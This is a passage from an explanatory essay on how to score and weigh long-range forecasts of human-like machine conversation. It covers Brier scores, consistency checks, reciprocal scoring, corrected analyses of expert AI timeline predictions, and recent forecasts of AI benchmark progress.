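For a criterion that machines have not met after 25 years, the evidence favors the "10%" reading instead, but it is much weaker. With constant hazard rates, the chance of 25 years without success was 97% under the "10%" reading and 56% under the "90%" reading, a ratio of only 1.7. Even someone who accepted the "90%" reading should have thought that machines might well not succeed within 25 years.

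A forecast can also be true but too vague to earn much credit. Someone who said in 2001 that machines had a 90% chance of becoming fluent by the year 3000 would get the same Brier score for that deadline, 0.01, as someone who said 90% by 2100, but the likelihoods of the two forecasts differ. Assuming a constant rate of arrival, the forecast for 3000 gave any single year around 2025 only a 0.22% chance, about a sixth of what the forecast for 2100 gave. A forecaster who spread a 50% chance evenly over the 2020s gave each of those years 5%, nearly four times as much as the forecast for 2100, but an arrival in 2045 would have counted heavily against them.

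Credit for a forecast also depends on what other people thought at the time. If every informed person in 2001 already gave a 90% chance that machines would converse like people by 2100, the speaker who agreed with them showed no special insight. Similarly, Brier's forecaster deserved credit only for beating a constant forecast of 30%.

### Checking that the probabilities fit together

A judge can begin to test an unsettled forecast at once if the forecaster has given more than one probability. A machine that is fluent by 2030 is also fluent by 2050, so a consistent forecaster must have

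P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2050) ≤ P(by 2100).

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 40% chance by 2050 and a 35% chance by 2100, and will buy or sell bets that pay £1 at those odds. An opponent sells the forecaster a bet on 2050 for 40p and buys one on 2100 for 35p. The opponent keeps the 5p difference if the event comes by 2050, because the two payouts cancel, or if it never comes, because neither bet pays. If it comes between the two dates, the opponent makes £1.05.

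*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. It tested eight language models against ten logical rules, including the one behind nested deadlines, on questions that settled within months. Models that broke the rules less tended to have better Brier scores later. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, such as one about conditional probabilities, but other rules were little help in predicting scores. There is some evidence that consistent people forecast better too. *How generalizable is good judgment?* cites earlier studies in which giving more weight to consistent forecasters made a group's combined forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average.

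The consistency check is better at exposing careless forecasts than at identifying good ones, because wrong forecasts can easily be consistent. A person who gives 1% for every deadline, or 99% for every deadline, passes the test. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, the model became no more accurate, and no more consistent on rules they had not targeted. One difficulty is that a judge can repair the 40% and 35% above by lowering the first or raising the second, and logic alone does not determine which is right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the model's own reasoning to guide the repair, and reports gains in both consistency and accuracy.

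### Lowering the chance as years pass

A forecaster should also lower the chance of meeting a fixed deadline as years pass without the event, unless other news offsets this. If *F*(*t*) is the original chance by time *t*, the chance that remains is

P(by 2100, given not by *t*) = (*F*(2100) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

With a constant hazard rate, a speaker who gave 90% in 2001 should give about 68% after fifty years without a fluent machine. The drop is smaller if the original forecast gave more weight to the later years. With the even spread, the speaker should still give 82%. If someone repeats 90% in 2051, the judge can ask what has made fluent machines more likely since 2001. The speaker may have a good reason, such as a machine that has just missed the pass mark.

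Unlike the chance of meeting a fixed deadline, the chance that machines will converse like people "within the next hundred years" stays at 90% however many years pass without success, provided the hazard rate is constant. An expert who always says that such machines are thirty years away may look foolish but could be consistent.

This check follows from the arithmetic of probability and needs no experiment to justify it, but it is hard to apply because news about computing arrives all the time. People may also be too confident about distant events. The research organisation Rethink Priorities studied forecasts on Metaculus and a similar website, PredictionBook, and found that people overestimated how often events would happen, apparently more so when the answer was further off. They may have started with probabilities that were too high, or failed to lower them as time passed.

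### Scoring nearer milestones

Someone with a forecast for 2100 can also forecast steps along the way, such as whether by 2030 a program will fool 45% of expert judges in an hour. We can score these forecasts sooner, and poor results give us a reason to doubt the longer one.

Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions on whether some development in AI would happen by a given date. The site's combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.203, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But only 11 of the developments happened, while the forecasts implied about 17.5. Always forecasting 27%, the share that happened, would have scored about 0.196, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew that share in advance. If the questions were independent and the forecasts accurate, the chance of 11 or fewer developments happening was only about 2.5%. Dillon points out that progress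 on one AI question tends to go with progress on others, which makes such a shortfall less surprising.

Half of these questions settled within 77 days. Doing well on them may have little to do with foreseeing the next 75 years, and Rethink Priorities notes that few public records exist of scored forecasts more than about a year ahead. Many milestones are also needed, since *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around a hundred questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. A milestone is informative only if it lies on the way to the event. The AGI-09 participants disagreed about whether machines would pass a Turing test before or after doing Nobel-level science, so a machine's success at one would have affected their forecasts for the other quite differently.

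### Grading forecasters on predicting one another

If nobody will know the outcome for decades, an organiser can divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer well will do best by working out the true answer themselves.

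In a test of this, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that prizes would be drawn at random. Their median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the third.

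A second measure added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a person's five percentile estimates. On this measure, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. The difference may not mean much, because the measure penalised people for expressing uncertainty. A forecaster could improve their expected score by giving the same number for all five estimates. The quantile score would have been fairer.

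Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. People might settle on an easy answer, friends in different groups might collude, and someone might ignore useful information because the other group doesn't have it. The researchers suggest using large groups to reduce the last problem. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

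Errors that all the forecasters share are harder to correct. If they have all read the same books and wrongly believe that fluent speech needs a body, they will predict one another's forecasts well and reward one another for the mistake. Choosing people with strong records helps only if success on questions lasting a few weeks carries over to questions lasting decades, which the experiment did not test. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still consider the method worthwhile but acknowledge that its benefits may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

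## Weighing the source and writing the verdict

Nobody has a long record of forecasting fluent machines, so a reader has to judge an expert's date by other means. The date should change the reader's mind only if experts' answers depend on when the machines will actually arrive. Suppose a reader gives fluent machines a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years, and an expert then says they are about twenty years away. If experts say this 60% of the time when the machines are coming that soon and 20% of the time when they are not, the reader should raise the estimate to about 56%. If the figures are 45% and 35%, because experts tend to say "twenty years" whatever the state of research, the reader should raise it only to about 36%.

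### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala found some sign that predictors tend to put human-level AI about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions in their collection that gave a timeline, 34 (36%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They mention a common explanation, which is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant now but can't be proved wrong during the predictor's current career.

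They also reported seeing no sign that experts add anything when estimating timelines. They labelled 62 of the predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert", and 34% of the expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column for expertise. It had eight columns for how people had arrived at their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", contained exactly 62 entries. It seems to have covered experts who gave a date without an argument and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

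Grace noticed only about ten obviously misplaced entries in the list of 95, though she did not check every entry carefully and thought another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. The "non-expert" group had only 33 members, so ten such errors could easily change the result. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' occupations.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
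|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' forecasts no longer look alike. AI researchers fall between the futurists, who expect AI sooner, and the people outside both fields, who expect it later. This doesn't show that the researchers are more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody could check which group was closest.

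The cluster around twenty years still holds after the correction, because it never depended on the faulty column. The experts also still disagree. Armstrong and Sotala often found gaps of fifty years between experts' dates, and with a gap that large, at least one of the two dates must be wrong by 25 years or more.

Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings holds up but is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer predictions have the same faults. But a prediction made since 1950 could fail by 2012 only if its date was less than 62 years ahead, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range. Also, someone who always predicts "twenty years" will eventually be right, so a newer prediction could resemble the failed ones and still be correct.

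Their general reason for distrusting these dates comes from research on expert judgement, not from the spreadsheet. That research suggests that people become good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI does so a few times in a career and may die before learning the answer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reached a similar conclusion from five case studies, including the Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's predictions. They found experts generally overconfident, and models more reliable than unaided judgement, although five famous cases are not a fair sample of what experts say.

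### Who speaks, and who asked them

In AI Impacts' cleaned version of the collection, the predicted dates vary a good deal with the predictor's field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. Some of this 18-year gap could arise because the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, a possibility AI Impacts did not check. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to become AGI researchers. A short timeline should therefore surprise and persuade a reader less when it comes from an AGI researcher than when it comes from another AI researcher.

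It also matters whether forecasters were asked for a date or volunteered one. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public statements by similar people, and concluded that surveys give dates on the order of a decade later. Individual results ranged from eleven years later, for a set of interviews with AI researchers, to two years earlier, for interviews with AGI researchers. AGI-09 came out seven years later, and three surveys fell within the range of the statements. The overall gap probably exists because people with exciting views are keener to publish them, while a survey also reaches people who would have kept quiet.

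The largest gap, 23 years, is the least reliable. AI Impacts compared a survey of people outside AI, whose median was 2085, with a median of 2062 for comparable statements. However, AI Impacts' own table of predictions since 2000 gives 2101 for such people, which would put the survey 16 years earlier than the statements. But the typical gap could also be larger than a decade, because the dates in the statements are often upper limits on the speaker's median year. A reader might reasonably treat a date from an interview or an essay as several years too early for the speaker's profession as a whole, but these figures don't justify a rule of adding ten years to every date.

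These predictors don't generally expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, although many people suspect they do. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at about that time, just soon enough for them to benefit. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. If it held, older people would expect a much shorter wait for AI than younger people, but in AI Impacts' data the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the predictor would die, and found that only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of that point.

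The law may still hold for other technologies. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, once plotted predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays. She did not keep the data. Someone who hopes to escape death has a motive to expect mind-copying within their lifetime, but a machine that talks well would not save anyone's life. The low correlation is evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking, because someone seeking money for a laboratory has a reason to promise results soon at any age.

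### How old long-range forecasts turned out

Some forecasts on other subjects are now old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he could score all the answers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

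On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the others' was 0.057. Always forecasting the overall frequency of change would have done worse, at about 0.08, so both groups knew something. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists, so they were not simply raising alarms. Expertise did not help on borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as those on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

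The samples were tiny. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Even so, the study is good evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. It also gives a reason to prefer a group's average to one person's opinion, since averaging improved accuracy most for the forecasts that looked furthest ahead.

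One of their results shows the risk of ranking forecasters by a single dramatic event. The nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did between 2007 and 2022, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.40 against 0.37. The arrival of fluent machines is also a single event, so an expert who is right about it may just have been lucky.

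People also tend to raise their probability estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance every five years, the chance over 25 years is 67%. Most of Tetlock's participants who began at 10% or more ended up below the figure this calculation gives. Someone who has thought mainly about the next few years may therefore understate the chance for the whole century, unless they have reason to expect the yearly chance to fall.

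Technology forecasts from the 1960s did worse than those of Tetlock's specialists. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000, from business computers to human hibernation. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, according to Luke Muehlhauser, who studied such exercises for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Kahn and Wiener also gave some innovations on a separate "less likely" list odds as high as five to one in favor, or about 83%. Muehlhauser (2017) infers that they gave each of the main hundred a higher chance than that, which makes them badly overconfident.

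According to Albright (2002), about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, while no more than about half did in any other field. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 90% probability, their Brier score for the whole list would be about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time, but their score for computers and communication would be 0.17. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already becoming steadily more powerful and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. This gives limited support to forecasts of machine conversation, because in 1967 there was no comparable trend in how well machines talked.

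In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that expert-based methods produced the largest share of forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods such as extending a trend came closest on timing. If that applies to conversation, an expert deserves more trust on whether machines will ever become fluent than on whether it will happen in 2035 or 2060. The sample sentence is closer to the first kind of claim because its deadline is distant.

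Other reviews are more encouraging. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 0.76, as judged by experts, for 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. This is hard to compare with the 45% for Kahn and Wiener because one group may have chosen easier things to predict.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old technology forecasts and found that almost all of them had that difficulty. The forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a well-informed amateur would have said at the time. Many forecasts were also too vague to grade, such as RAND's forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count.

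### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Experts and professional forecasters have recently made many short-range predictions about AI, and they have mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests of ability. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict model scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected, and in a second round in 2023 they underestimated it again.

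Reviews disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, but the Steinhardt remark it quotes in support mentions only forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which gives more detail, says superforecasters were furthest off, while Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. It adds that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

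In a larger contest, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022 to forecast long-term risks, along with nearer events that it could check. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across those 38, which covered AI as well as subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. On the AI tests, both groups again expected less progress than occurred.

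The institute's standing panel made the same kind of error more recently. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members predicted the best score any model would achieve on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably substantially underestimating progress.

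The conclusion is reasonable, but the new score is weak evidence for it. A reader commented on the article that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the fifteen problems, and that earlier models had solved three different ones between them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of fifteen about 5% of the time. When several models try, the best score is even more likely to be partly due to luck.

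The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 will soon allow a better check. They predict the longest software tasks a model will be able to complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The best model at the time could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. Experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. If these forecasts also prove too low, the case for moving the panel's longer-range dates earlier will be stronger.

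### Why the errors run in both directions

Experts are not always too cautious, so a reader cannot simply subtract some years from every date. Fye and colleagues found technology forecasts as likely to be too early as too late. The six oldest predictions in AI Impacts' collection, all from before 1980, put human-level AI less than thirty years away, and it did not arrive in that time. Metaculus forecasters also expected more AI developments than happened by the dates in their questions.

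Forecasts of when machines would pass the Turing test have been both too early and too late, possibly about the same event. By the weak criterion, machines first passed in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing expected in 1950 and 15 years earlier than the median date the AGI-09 participants gave in 2009.

Armstrong and Sotala draw a distinction that may explain part of this. People can predict fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only steady work and money, but nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up. Mathematicians rarely guess when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. In his calculation about sixty programmers, Turing treated conversation mainly as steady work. Forecasters who overlook a missing idea will name dates that are too early. Once somebody finds the idea and companies start spending heavily on it, progress can speed up, and people who remember the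 slow decades will name dates that are too late. This explanation fits the history, but such explanations are easy to construct afterwards.

Forecasters also tend to make different mistakes about different events. A score on a fixed set of questions can jump as soon as a better model appears. A new product or a formal contest also needs customers, organisers or permission, any of which can delay it. Forecasters who underestimate test scores may therefore still predict too early a date for machines that the public can use.

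The sensible adjustment is to widen the expert's distribution. If an expert gives fluent machines a 2% chance by 2030 and a 98% chance by 2100, a reader might change these to 8% and 90%. The exact figures are a matter of judgement, but both should move closer to 50%. An error of twenty or thirty years matters less for a distant deadline than for a particular year.

### The verdict on the sample sentence

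A judge writing in October 2026 could put the verdict like this:

The sentence was spoken at the start of 2001, so its deadline is the end of 2100, and "will" suggests that the speaker was between 60% and 99% sure. The forecast is still open under the middling criterion, which requires a program to fool 45% of judges in up to 30 minutes of typing, because nobody has run that test. It came true in March 2025 under the weak criterion, which requires fooling only 30% of judges in five minutes, and this gives it a Brier score between 0.0001 and 0.16. The speaker deserves modest credit for this, because a 90% forecast made an arrival around 2025 between 1 and 19 times as probable as a sceptic's "10% by 2100" did, depending on how each spread the chance over the century. The speaker gave no reasons and has no track record, so the sentence should hardly change anyone's view of when a machine will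 meet the middling criterion.

A judge who can write only one word should write "open", since the middle criterion is closest to the sentence's meaning. The credit does not depend much on the probability assigned to "will". Assuming constant hazard rates, the ratio is about 7 if the speaker was 60% sure, 13 at 90% and 14 at 99%.

### The sentence as a forecast that can be scored

In 2001 the speaker could have said this instead:

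> "The chance that a program able to pass the following test will exist is 13% by the end of 2025, 50% by the end of 2055 and 90% by the end of 2100. The other 10% covers later dates and the possibility that no such program ever exists. At least 200 ordinary adults act as judges, and each types with the program and a hidden person side by side, in one language and on any subject, for up to 30 minutes. The program and the person both present themselves as adults fluent in that language, and the judge and the person each earn a bonus if the judge is right. The program passes if at least 45% of the judges take it for the person. A test held after one of these dates counts towards that date if the program existed by then and has not changed since. The forecast stands even if research stops. A panel of three settles any dispute. The forecaster chooses one member, a critic chooses another, and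 those two choose the third."

The probabilities assume that the speaker was 90% sure and that the hazard rate grows in proportion to time.

The speaker should also have asked some educated people outside the field for the same three probabilities in the same week, a comparison Muehlhauser found missing from old forecasts. Suppose these outsiders had answered 5%, 25% and 60%. If no program able to pass existed by the end of 2025, their Brier score for the first date would be 0.003, slightly better than the speaker's 0.017. If such a program appears by 2055, the speaker's score for the second date will be 0.25, much better than the outsiders' 0.56.
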